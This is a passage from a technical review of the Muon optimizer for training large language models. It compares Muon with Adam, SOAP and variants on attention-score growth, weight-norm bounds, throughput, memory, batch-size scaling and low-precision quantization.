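Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalized vectors entering the layer, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the spectral norm. Normalization limits the first two factors, so uncontrolled growth in the scores must come from the weights. If the spectral norms of $W_q$ and $W_k$ both double, the largest possible score quadruples.

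Moonshot hypothesizes that Muon is more likely than Adam to increase these norms. A singular value of the weights grows when an update contains a term along the same pair of directions. Muon's update has many terms of equal size, while a few large terms dominate Adam's, so Muon's is more likely to contain a term that aligns with a pair of directions already in the weights.

This argument counts the chances but not the size of each hit. When the two optimizers' updates have the same root-mean-square size, each of Muon's terms is much smaller than Adam's largest ones. If an update's directions are unrelated to those of the weights, the two effects cancel exactly. For an $m \times n$ update $\Delta W$ and any singular directions $u$ and $v$ of the weights, the average squared push is

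$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u^\top \Delta W\, v)^2\right] = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}{mn},$$

which depends only on the root-mean-square size of the entries. The hypothesis therefore requires Muon's updates to line up with the weights in some systematic way. This could happen if a weak gradient keeps pointing in the same direction, because Muon enlarges it to the same size as a strong one. Moonshot's supporting evidence is that Moonlight's weights have more evenly spread singular values than weights trained with Adam, but this does not show that the largest one is bigger.

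Moonshot says that attention scores exploded more often with Muon than with AdamW in its experiments, but it gives no AdamW curve for comparison. Su also found very high scores in DeepSeek-V3, a model trained with Adam, so the problem is not unique to Muon.

### Runs in which the scores stayed stable

In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured attention scores in a 160-million-parameter model trained with Muon. The highest score in each of its 12 layers was between 5.6 and 8.4, with no sign of runaway growth.

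| Model | Limits used with Muon | Highest attention score |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | normalized queries and keys, no weight decay | 5.6–8.4, depending on the layer |
| Moonlight, 16 billion | weight decay | 120, then falling |
| Moonshot's test model, 53 billion | no QK-Clip | above 1,000 |
| Kimi K2, 1.04 trillion | weight decay and QK-Clip | held at about 100, then falling |

The small model's architecture prevented attention scores from exploding, so the model does not show that Muon is safe at small scale. Wang and colleagues normalized the queries and keys without learned gains, so each vector has length $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the number of channels in the head. The dot product of a query and a key therefore cannot exceed $d_h$, however large the weights become. Wang and colleagues say that their result holds only for this model size and normalization.

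The researchers had measured the scores to check a different finding, that Muon helps little on the query and key matrices. Training everything inside the blocks with Muon gave a validation loss of 3.565, compared with 3.924 for Adam. Using Adam only for the queries and keys gave 3.586, which kept about 94% of the improvement over Adam. Developers could therefore try to keep the scores from growing by training those matrices with Adam, although nobody has shown that this works in a large model. Doing so would also weaken the protection against outliers, because the query and key matrices read from the residual stream and Adam would again give separate step sizes to weights tied to individual channels.

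*MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned a model on targets supplied by a version of the same model. The highest attention score also remained stable in this experiment, staying within 1% of its starting value under both AdamW and Muon. About 27 heads already had scores above 100, which they used to form attention sinks. Clipping at Kimi K2's threshold would have rescaled those heads even though they were working normally, so a suitable threshold depends on the model.

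These additions make it harder to isolate Muon's own effect. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delving into Muon and Beyond* that comparisons of optimizers often include QK-Norm, QK-Clip or weight decay. For example, the six-optimizer study by Vlassis and colleagues used an architecture with QK-Norm, so it could not have detected growing attention scores as a weakness of Muon.

### What weight decay guarantees

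Muon with weight decay already has a limit on its weights, at least on paper. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, explain the argument, which they credit to Pethick and colleagues. Let $O$ be an orthogonalized update, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Since the spectral norm of $O$ is at most 1,

$$W_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)W - \eta O \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lVert W_{\text{new}}\rVert_* \le (1-\eta\lambda)\lVert W\rVert_* + \eta.$$

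If $\lVert W\rVert_*$ is $1/\lambda$, the right-hand side is also $1/\lambda$, because the decay removes exactly what the update can add. Weights that start below $1/\lambda$ therefore stay below it. If the developer multiplies each update by a constant $s$, the limit becomes $s/\lambda$. The argument assumes that orthogonalization never produces a singular value above 1, but Muon's usual polynomial can produce values of up to about 1.2, which raises the limit by about 20%.

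Consider a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with the common scaling factor of $0.2\sqrt{4096} = 12.8$ and a weight decay of 0.1, the value used for Moonlight. The limit on the spectral norm is 12.8/0.1, or 128. To reach it, nearly every update would have to push in the same direction. If successive updates were unrelated and the learning rate were 0.001, the entries of $W$ would settle at a root-mean-square size of about

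$$0.2\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}} = 0.2\sqrt{\frac{0.001}{0.2}} \approx 0.014,$$

and a random matrix with entries of that size has a spectral norm of about 1.8. The guaranteed limit is 70 times higher.

For attention scores the limit is even looser, because two matrices contribute. A normalized vector with 4,096 channels has a length of 64. If the query and key matrices both reached a norm of 128, a head with 128 channels could in principle produce a score of

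$$\frac{64 \times 64 \times 128 \times 128}{\sqrt{128}} \approx 5.9 \text{ million}.$$

QK-Clip's threshold of 100 is about 59,000 times lower than the guaranteed limit on attention scores. The guarantee rules out infinite weights but is almost no help in predicting whether scores will reach 1,000. Park and colleagues used a weaker weight decay of 0.01, which would make the limit on each matrix ten times higher. Wang and colleagues used no weight decay in their 160-million-parameter model, so it had no limit.

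In the worst case, AdamW is worse than Muon, because its whole update can go into a single direction. But Moonshot saw attention scores explode more often with Muon, so the worst case poorly predicts what happens in practice.

### A bounded activation can still be an outlier

A limit on a matrix's spectral norm restricts the length of its output vector. Since no channel can be larger than the whole vector, this also restricts the largest activation. But the limit does not control how the length is divided among the channels.

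Even a perfectly orthogonal weight matrix, whose singular values are all exactly 1, can create an outlier channel. Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels, all equal to 1, so its length is 64. Multiplying it by a Hadamard matrix scaled to be orthogonal can produce a vector with 64 in one channel and zero in all the others. The length is unchanged, but the RMS kurtosis rises from 1, the best possible value, to 4,096, the worst.

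In the rounding scheme described earlier, the relative error depends only on the relative sizes of the activations in a vector. If every activation became 100 times smaller, the 4-bit step would shrink by the same factor and the relative error would stay the same. Smaller activations help mainly with number formats that have a fixed range, where a very large value would overflow.

### Holding each matrix at a fixed norm

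Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, replace the loose limit from weight decay with an exact one. Their Spectral Sphere Optimizer (SSO) keeps the spectral norm of each hidden weight matrix at

$$R = c\,\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output channels and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 1$, the root-mean-square size of a layer's output cannot exceed that of its input. In their tests, a value of 2 gave the lowest loss. A square matrix would then have a norm of 2, compared with the limit of 128 in the example above.

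One step of SSO works like this:

1. Update the momentum matrix $M$ and divide it by its overall size.
2. Find the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the weights $W$ and its directions $u_1$ and $v_1$.
3. Multiply $W$ by $R/\sigma_1$, which restores its spectral norm to exactly $R$.
4. Search for a number $\mu$ such that orthogonalizing $M + \mu\, u_1 v_1^\top$ gives an update $\Phi$ with $u_1^\top \Phi\, v_1 = 0$.
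5. Take the step $W \leftarrow W - \eta R\,\Phi$.

Under the condition in step 4, the update does not stretch or shrink the weights along their strongest direction, so small steps hardly change the spectral norm. Step 3 corrects the remaining drift, and the hidden matrices need no weight decay. A simpler variant, MuonSphere, skips the search by setting $\mu = 0$, which makes it Muon with the weights rescaled before every update. Neither variant depends on the coordinate axes, so both keep Muon's symmetry for the matrices they train.

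Xie and colleagues compared AdamW, Muon, MuonSphere and SSO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. They averaged accuracy over eight standard benchmarks.

| Optimizer | Average accuracy | Time per step relative to Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 54.75 | −2.1% |
| Muon | 55.26 | 0 |
| MuonSphere | 56.19 | +1.0% |
| SSO | 56.35 | +11.5% |

AdamW finished with a validation loss of 2.588. Muon reached that loss in 12% fewer steps and SSO in 19% fewer. Their steps took longer than AdamW's, so Muon needed about 10% less time overall and SSO about 8% less. The time SSO spent on its extra search cancelled its advantage over Muon. MuonSphere was nearly as accurate as SSO with almost no extra overhead, and Xie and colleagues recommend it when speed matters more than accuracy.

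SSO had the lowest loss in both a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active, and a narrow model with 200 layers. AdamW's loss spiked repeatedly in the 200-layer model.

In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the largest attention activations and the root-mean-square size of the feed-forward activations became about 100 times larger with AdamW than with the other optimizers, including Muon. Muon's activations drifted slightly during training, while SSO's stayed constant. Fixing the norms therefore added little to the effect of Muon with ordinary weight decay. AdamW's learning rate of 0.005 may explain part of its disadvantage. That rate gave AdamW its lowest loss, but it is five times the rate at which He and colleagues found severe outliers.

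The abstract also claims that SSO suppresses outliers, but these measurements do not establish that, because they show how large the activations are without comparing one channel with the rest. Xie and colleagues write that "the residual stream remains the primary source of outliers", and they leave low-precision training for future work. Where the outliers remain fits the earlier argument about where a transformer has preferred axes. SSO constrains the matrices inside the blocks, but an Adam-like optimizer still trains the embeddings, and the residual stream sums the outputs of every block.

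### Muon with Lipschitz bounds

Newhouse and colleagues limited the whole network instead of each matrix separately. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz bound $K$ if changing its input never changes its output by more than $K$ times as much:

$$\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert \le K\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert.$$

For a single matrix, the smallest such $K$ is its spectral norm. A bound for the network combines the bounds of its layers, so it can grow exponentially with depth.

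Several methods can enforce a maximum weight norm after each update. Spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix, while a spectral cap uses a polynomial, much as Muon does, to reduce only the singular values that are too large. In 2,400 training runs on small networks, weight decay and spectral normalization reached the same loss with a lower Lipschitz bound under Muon than under AdamW. Muon's updates have a known size limit, which makes the weights easier to control even if Muon does not keep them small by itself.

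The larger experiment used a 145-million-parameter transformer from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to reach a given loss as quickly as possible. The maximum norm in the table is adjusted for each matrix's shape, and the largest activation comes from a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Maximum norm | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
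| Spectral normalization | 16 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |

With a maximum norm of 16, the constrained model matched the baseline's accuracy and its largest activation was over 900 times smaller, but it needed four times as much training data. Its guaranteed Lipschitz bound was $10^{264}$, which is too large to be useful, though its actual activations were far smaller than the worst case allowed. Only the most tightly constrained model had a meaningful bound, of 10, and its accuracy was much lower.

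Newhouse and colleagues built on the speedrun and kept its other training methods fixed, which suggests that their baseline also used Muon. If so, Muon did not prevent an activation of 148,480. The baseline's feed-forward layers may be partly responsible, because their activation function, ReLU², squares positive inputs. An input of about 385 would produce that value. The constrained models use a smoother function that does not square its input.

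Unlike the baseline, the constrained models also have no normalization layers, and each block adds only a small fraction of its output to the residual stream. With these changes, training diverged without the limit on the weights. The experiment does not show how much of the drop in activation size came from the limit and how much from the new architecture.

Newhouse and colleagues suggest that such small activations could make low-precision training and inference easier. They already used 8-bit floating-point numbers for most matrix multiplications when training their constrained models. Whether 4-bit integers would work depends on the size of typical activations as well as the largest. If the largest magnitude in a vector is 160, 4-bit rounding turns every value with a magnitude below about 11 into zero.

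## Training loss, speed and memory at billion-parameter scale

Muon slows each training step by 2 to 4% compared with Adam, and it needs less memory. Shampoo and SOAP need about three times as much memory as Adam and can be much slower. Muon and SOAP usually reach a given loss with fewer training tokens than Adam, but the saving depends on model size, batch size and how well tuned Adam is.

### Throughput, memory and compile times

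Park and colleagues compared the optimizers using JAX on a TPU v4-512 slice, a large group of Google's AI chips. In the table, $L$ is the number of blocks and $D$ is the width. The memory figures are theoretical.

| Optimizer | Tokens per second | Memory | Compile time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4.07 million | $36LD^2$ | 2 min 30 s |
| Muon | 3.99 million | $24LD^2$ | 3 min 48 s |
| Shampoo | 3.07 million | about $113LD^2$ | 24 min 24 s |
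| SOAP | not given | about $101LD^2$ | at least 3 hours |

At these speeds, training on a trillion tokens would take about 68 hours with Adam, 70 with Muon and 90 with Shampoo.

The memory figures match a count of stored numbers. In a LLaMA-style block, attention has four $D \times D$ matrices, and the feed-forward layer has three matrices that connect the residual stream's $D$ channels to about $\tfrac{8}{3}D$ hidden ones. That makes $4D^2 + 3 \times \tfrac{8}{3}D^2 = 12D^2$ weights per block. Adam stores the weights, an average of the gradients and an average of the squared gradients, all the same size, which gives $36LD^2$ numbers across $L$ blocks. Muon doesn't store the average of squared gradients, so it needs $24LD^2$.

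SOAP stores everything Adam does, plus $L$, $R$ and their eigenvectors for every weight matrix (this $L$ is the covariance matrix, not the number of blocks). For one block, the two covariance matrices take

$$4 \times 2D^2 + 3 \times \left(D^2 + \tfrac{64}{9}D^2\right) = \tfrac{97}{3}D^2,$$

and the eigenvectors take as much again. Adding both to Adam's $36D^2$ gives $\tfrac{302}{3}D^2$, or about $101D^2$. Shampoo's figure is exactly $12D^2$ higher, one extra number per weight, which may be an average that it keeps for grafting.

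About two-thirds of SOAP's extra memory goes to the feed-forward hidden channels, because they are the wider side of each feed-forward matrix. A version that rotated only the residual-stream side of these matrices would need about $58LD^2$. It should also keep the residual stream's symmetry, which the hidden channels lack because they already have preferred axes.

These counts leave out gradients, activations and embeddings. *NorMuon* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a model with 5.4 billion parameters, the optimizer's stored averages alone took 40.6 GB with AdamW and 21.1 GB with Muon.

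The compile times are specific to JAX, which compiles the whole training program before the first step. A three-hour compile matters little in a run that lasts weeks, but it is a serious obstacle for a team that wants to try many short runs. It need not rule SOAP out, since Wen, Hall and colleagues also used JAX on TPUs in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) and trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters with SOAP after splitting its large matrices into blocks.

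Muon's slowdown is similar on GPUs. NVIDIA measured training speed on its GB300 chips in trillions of operations per second per GPU. Kimi K2 ran about 2% slower with Muon than with AdamW, at 1,029 compared with 1,051. Muon's total rate was higher, at 1,080, but that included 51 for its own Newton–Schulz iterations, which process no text. Without those iterations, Qwen3 30B-A3B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, ran at 686 with Muon and 713 with AdamW, a slowdown of 4%. On older A100 chips, Li and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 3%.

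Muon's overhead stays low only if the software divides the work well among GPUs. Adam updates each weight separately, so developers can cut the weights into slices of any shape and give each GPU one slice. Muon, Shampoo and SOAP need whole matrices. Li and colleagues assign each matrix to one GPU, which gathers the pieces, orthogonalizes the momentum and sends the result back. This raises communication from 12 to 16 bytes per parameter at each step. Without this division of work, the slowdown rose from 3% to 8%.

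NVIDIA's software can reduce overhead by having each GPU orthogonalize only the piece of a matrix it already holds. The effect on outliers should depend on where the software splits the matrix. Splitting between attention heads or feed-forward hidden channels leaves every piece with all the residual-stream channels, which preserves the stream's symmetry, while splitting between stream channels would limit the symmetry to rotations within each piece. The same applies to the blocks that make SOAP practical.

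### How the speed-up changes with scale

Wen and colleagues tested 11 optimizers on LLaMA-style models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They suspected that many published speed-ups came from poorly tuned AdamW baselines. In one common recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training twice as fast. They therefore tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved. For the largest models, they extrapolated settings from those that worked best on smaller models.

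They define speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needs. No optimizer exceeded 1.4. Muon and SOAP reached about 1.3 at 130 million parameters but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. Other studies fit this pattern once their savings are converted to the same measure:

| Parameters | Study | Muon's speed-up over Adam or AdamW |
|---|---|---|
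| 130 million | Wen and colleagues | about 1.3 |
| 162 million | Frans and colleagues | 1.20–1.25 |
| 1.1 billion | Li and colleagues | 1.12 |
| 1.2 billion | Wen and colleagues | about 1.1 |
| 1.7 billion | Xie and colleagues | 1.14 |
| 5.4 billion | Li and colleagues | 1.06 |

Since each Muon step takes about 3% longer, a speed-up of 1.06 would save only about 3% of the training time.

Part of the decline may come from the larger model having less data relative to its size. Wen and colleagues found that the speed-up grows with the number of tokens per parameter. Li and colleagues trained both of their models on 50 billion tokens, which is 45 per parameter for the smaller model and 9 for the larger.

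At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon still reached lower loss than AdamW but no longer scored better on benchmarks. After 193 billion tokens, the Muon model averaged 66.98 and the AdamW model 67.15. Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would end with slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model was about a sixth of that size.

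The ranking of Muon and SOAP also depends on the amount of data. Muon was the best optimizer tested at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but SOAP overtook it at 160 for two of the three smaller model sizes, and at 320 for the third. Wen and colleagues suspect that SOAP's average of squared gradients becomes more useful in long runs. Park and colleagues trained their trillion-token model on about 700 tokens per parameter. If the trend continues that far, SOAP might have given them a lower loss than Muon, although it would have needed much more computing resources.

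How Muon compares with Adam also depends on batch size. In a benchmark by Semenov and colleagues (2025), two refined versions of Adam beat Muon. Wen and colleagues, who used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, attribute most of the disagreement between the two studies to the benchmark's smaller batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. Small batches give noisy gradients, and Muon raises weak gradient directions to the same size as strong ones even when the weak ones are mostly noise.

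### Muon on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters

If noise limits Muon's performance, Muon should do best with very large batches. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this on two mixture-of-experts models. One has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other has 72 billion, with 8 billion active, and was trained on 1 trillion. Both combine attention with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the earlier text instead of using every earlier token directly.

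Larger batches let more GPUs work at once and reduce the number of sequential steps. Training on 3 trillion tokens takes about 119,000 steps with this study's standard batch size of 25 million tokens, and about 40,000 with 75 million.

A larger batch also calls for a higher learning rate. The variance of a gradient averaged over $B$ tokens is proportional to $1/B$, so the variance of a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ is proportional to $\eta^2/B$. To keep that variance constant, $\eta$ must rise in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$, or by 73% when the batch triples. Khona and colleagues used this rule. They started their larger-batch runs with a batch of 2 million tokens and doubled it at intervals until it reached full size.

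In a mixture-of-experts model, a large batch causes more difficulty for some layers than for others. The 30-billion-parameter model sends each token to 6 of its 128 experts, so with even routing each expert processes about 1.2 million tokens from a batch of 25 million, while the attention layers process all 25 million.

| Benchmark | 30B, AdamW, 25M batch | 30B, Muon, 25M | 30B, Muon, 50M | 30B, Muon, 75M | 72B, AdamW, 25M | 72B, Muon, 50M |
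|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.38 | 73.71 | 74.80 | 74.00 | 74.59 | 74.89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.45 | 58.19 | 56.77 | 55.61 | 57.52 | 59.60 |
| Coding average | 62.22 | 62.23 | 63.70 | 61.89 | 58.97 | 63.48 |
| Mathematics average | 79.65 | 82.52 | 81.57 | 81.47 | 84.04 | 80.79 |
| Common-sense average | 81.89 | 82.38 | 82.28 | 82.61 | 82.66 | 83.31 |

At the same batch size, Muon matched or beat AdamW in every row for the 30-billion-parameter model, and its training loss was lower and had fewer spikes. With three times the batch size, and so about a third of the steps, the Muon model still scored about as well as the AdamW model or better. The ability to train with larger batches may be Muon's most useful advantage for a developer with a very large cluster.

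The table does not support the stronger claim by Khona and colleagues that Muon "continues to improve as batch size scales". Doubling the batch size raised two of the five scores and lowered three, and four of the five were lower with a tripled batch than with a doubled one.

The 72-billion-parameter comparison is harder to interpret because the two runs differed in batch size and in whether the batch grew during training, as well as in optimizer. Muon scored 4.5 points higher in coding and 3.3 points lower in mathematics, but the optimizer may not be responsible for either difference.

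AdamW did worse with larger batches. Khona and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model with AdamW on 1 trillion tokens at batches of 25 and 50 million, using the same gradual increase and learning-rate rule, which did not help AdamW as they had helped Muon. They suspect that AdamW's average of squared gradients becomes badly calibrated when there is little noise. But they did not retune its averaging constants or $\epsilon$ for the larger batch, so AdamW's limit may be higher than these runs suggest.

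Khona and colleagues used AdamW rather than Muon to train the short convolution filters in the hybrid models' Mamba layers. These filters apply the same few weights at every position, and orthogonalizing their updates worsened accuracy and sometimes made training fail.

They did not measure activation outliers or test 4-bit rounding. But they trained the 30-billion-parameter architecture with both optimizers at the same batch size, so the two models would make a good comparison at a much larger scale than any existing quantization study.

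Some developers already use Muon for their largest models. The Kimi K2 and Motif 3 reports describe using it, and NVIDIA names GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as another example.

### Making SOAP stable with large batches

SOAP was unstable at first with large batches. Its standard implementation recomputes the eigenvectors only every ten steps or so to save time, and it leaves the current gradient out of the calculation. With batches of 12.5 million tokens, a 621-million-parameter model trained this way had gradient surges followed by loss spikes. It eventually recovered, but an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Khona and colleagues blame outdated eigenvectors, since gradients change quickly early in training and SOAP was scaling them along directions that no longer fitted.

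Recomputing the axes at every step eliminated the loss spikes only when the calculation also included the current gradient. To save time, the new version multiplies the old eigenvectors by the updated $L$ or $R$ and makes the results perpendicular again with a QR decomposition. Computing the eigenvectors from scratch gave nearly the same loss.

A further change, which Khona and colleagues took from an optimizer called KL-Shampoo, made training more stable still. It weights each covariance matrix by the inverse of the other:

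$$L \leftarrow \beta L + \frac{1-\beta}{n}\, G R^{-1} G^\top, \qquad R \leftarrow \beta R + \frac{1-\beta}{m}\, G^\top L^{-1} G.$$

In ordinary SOAP, the eigenvalues of $L$ grow with the squares of the gradient's singular values, but this change makes them grow with the singular values themselves. If the singular values range from 1 down to $10^{-4}$, the eigenvalues of the ordinary $L$ go down to $10^{-8}$, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to resolve reliably next to 1. With the change, they go down only to $10^{-4}$. Neither repair depends on the original coordinate axes, so both should preserve SOAP's symmetry.

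Khona and colleagues compared the repaired optimizer, KL-SOAP, with Muon on the Qwen3 30B-A3B architecture, with batches of up to about 100 million tokens. KL-SOAP had a slightly lower loss for most of training. Muon with an exact singular value decomposition also had a slightly lower loss than ordinary Muon, so part of KL-SOAP's advantage may come from the error in Muon's approximation.

They recommend KL-SOAP over Muon wherever memory allows, but give no step times to support this. The main way to speed up SOAP is to recompute its axes less often, but the repair requires recomputing them frequently, which greatly slowed SOAP in tests by Frans and colleagues. Large batches would reduce the slowdown per token, because each update would cover many more tokens. Khona and colleagues did not train the hybrid models with SOAP, so those would need a separate test.

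### Training in 8-bit arithmetic

Khona and colleagues also trained both hybrid models with Muon in MXFP8, an 8-bit floating-point format in which each small block of values has its own scale. The runs covered 1 trillion tokens in batches of 50 million. Training loss was slightly worse than with 16-bit training, but most benchmark scores were higher.

| Benchmark | 30B, 16-bit | 30B, MXFP8 | 72B, 16-bit | 72B, MXFP8 |
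|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.33 | 67.84 | 74.89 | 75.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.20 | 50.37 | 59.6 | 61.6 |
| Coding average | 56.55 | 58.78 | 63.48 | 64.02 |
| Mathematics average | 77.64 | 76.31 | 80.79 | 83.15 |
| Common-sense average | 78.76 | 79.46 | 83.31 | 83.53 |

Less precise arithmetic is unlikely to have made the larger model better at mathematics. Its loss was also slightly worse, so gains of this size probably reflect chance differences between runs. In that case, many of the one- to three-point differences between Muon and AdamW could also be due to chance.

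The result shows that Muon works with 8-bit training at this model size, but it is weak evidence about outliers. MXFP8 gives each small block of values its own scale, so one very large value affects only the others in its block. There was also no AdamW run in MXFP8 for comparison.

### NorMuon

NorMuon is a variant of Muon that adds a separate step size for each neuron, meaning each output channel of a weight matrix. Li and colleagues noticed that Muon's updates have nearly equal singular values but still change some neurons much more than others. If row $i$ of the orthogonalized update $O$ holds the $n$ weights of neuron $i$, NorMuon computes

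$$v_i \leftarrow \beta_2 v_i + (1-\beta_2)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_j O_{ij}^2, \qquad \hat{O}_{ij} = \frac{O_{ij}}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

and then rescales the whole matrix to the usual size. It stores only one extra number per neuron, so its memory use is almost the same as Muon's.

At 1.1 billion parameters, NorMuon needed 21.7% fewer steps than Adam to reach the same loss, and Muon needed 10.4% fewer. At 5.4 billion, the savings were 13.9% for NorMuon and 6.1% for Muon. The 11.31% improvement over Muon given in the abstract is the difference between the two savings at 1.1 billion parameters, both of which are percentages of Adam's steps. As a percentage of Muon's steps, NorMuon's saving is 12.6%.

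These results may overstate the gains over Adam. Li and colleagues used a base learning rate of 0.0004 for every optimizer in these runs, while Wen and colleagues generally found that rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at 520 million parameters. The batch sizes and model sizes differ, but a tenfold gap suggests that Adam could have done better with tuning.

NorMuon might allow outliers because it again uses statistics tied to individual coordinates. In the matrices that write to the residual stream, each neuron corresponds to one channel. NorMuon therefore gives each channel its own step size, as Adam does for each weight, and the rotation symmetry no longer holds in general.

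The effect might be small, because the matrices that write to the residual stream normally have at least as many inputs as outputs. Every row of an exactly orthogonalized update to such a matrix has length 1, so dividing by the row's size changes nothing. The up-projection, which leads from the stream to the hidden channels, has more outputs than inputs, so its row lengths can vary widely even when orthogonalization is exact. But the hidden channels have preferred axes with or without this division.

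In practice, Newton–Schulz is only approximate, and Li and colleagues found that NorMuon worked less well when they applied it only to matrices with more outputs than inputs. The normalization must therefore matter for the other matrices too, possibly including those that write to the residual stream. It could encourage outlier channels by favouring the original axes, or discourage them by preventing unusually large updates to any channel. Li and colleagues did not measure outliers, so a developer who wants an outlier-free model cannot assume that results for Muon apply to NorMuon.

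### Low-precision optimizer states

Developers can also save memory during training by quantizing the optimizer's state, the averages it keeps between steps. This is separate from quantizing the model, because the optimizer's state isn't needed after training. A model trained with an 8-bit optimizer state may still have activations that round badly to 4 bits.

Muon's momentum can be stored in 8 bits with little effect on loss. Gupta, Celente and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* on models with 162 million to 2.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, the final loss averaged 2.346 over five seeds, compared with 2.345 at full precision. Optimizer states took up to 62% less memory. The embeddings and other parameters trained with AdamW kept 32-bit states, which limited the saving.

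The same simple rounding made AdamW diverge because AdamW, unlike Muon, divides by the square root of a stored average of squared gradients. Suppose the largest average in a group is 1 and another is 0.001. The 8-bit step is 1/127, or about 0.008, so the smaller value rounds to zero. AdamW should divide by about 0.03 but instead divides by $\epsilon$, typically $10^{-8}$, which makes the update about three million times too large.

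Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *MuonQ* that plain 4-bit rounding of Muon's momentum left a lasting gap in training loss, which grew with model size. For GPT-2 Large, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 43.8 to 39.6. Orthogonalization removes errors in the singular values but keeps errors in the singular vectors, and can enlarge them.

MuonQ stores the strongest singular directions separately from the rest of the momentum and places more of its rounding levels near zero, where most of the values lie. It recovered an average of 43.3 and used up to 7.3 times less memory for the optimizer's state.

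Khona and colleagues expect numerical noise to become a bigger problem as models grow, even without deliberate rounding. The gradients of larger matrices have more very small singular values, and the 16-bit format that Muon uses for Newton–Schulz has a relative precision of about 0.8%. Much of what Muon enlarges could therefore be rounding error.

Training the model itself in 4-bit arithmetic is even harder. In *StoSignSGD*, Yu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that AdamW and Muon both diverged in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, at every model size tested. The models used the OLMo 2 architecture and had up to 370 million parameters. Optimizers that use only the sign of each entry, including their own method and the earlier Lion, remained stable.

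Vlassis and colleagues, by contrast, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with Muon and 4-bit rounding. Their QuEST method applies a Hadamard transform before rounding, while an FP4 recipe may use different safeguards or round more of the calculation, including the gradients. Muon's stability at 4 bits therefore probably depends on the whole recipe. The failures in FP4 do not show that a model trained with Muon at higher precision would be hard to quantize afterwards.
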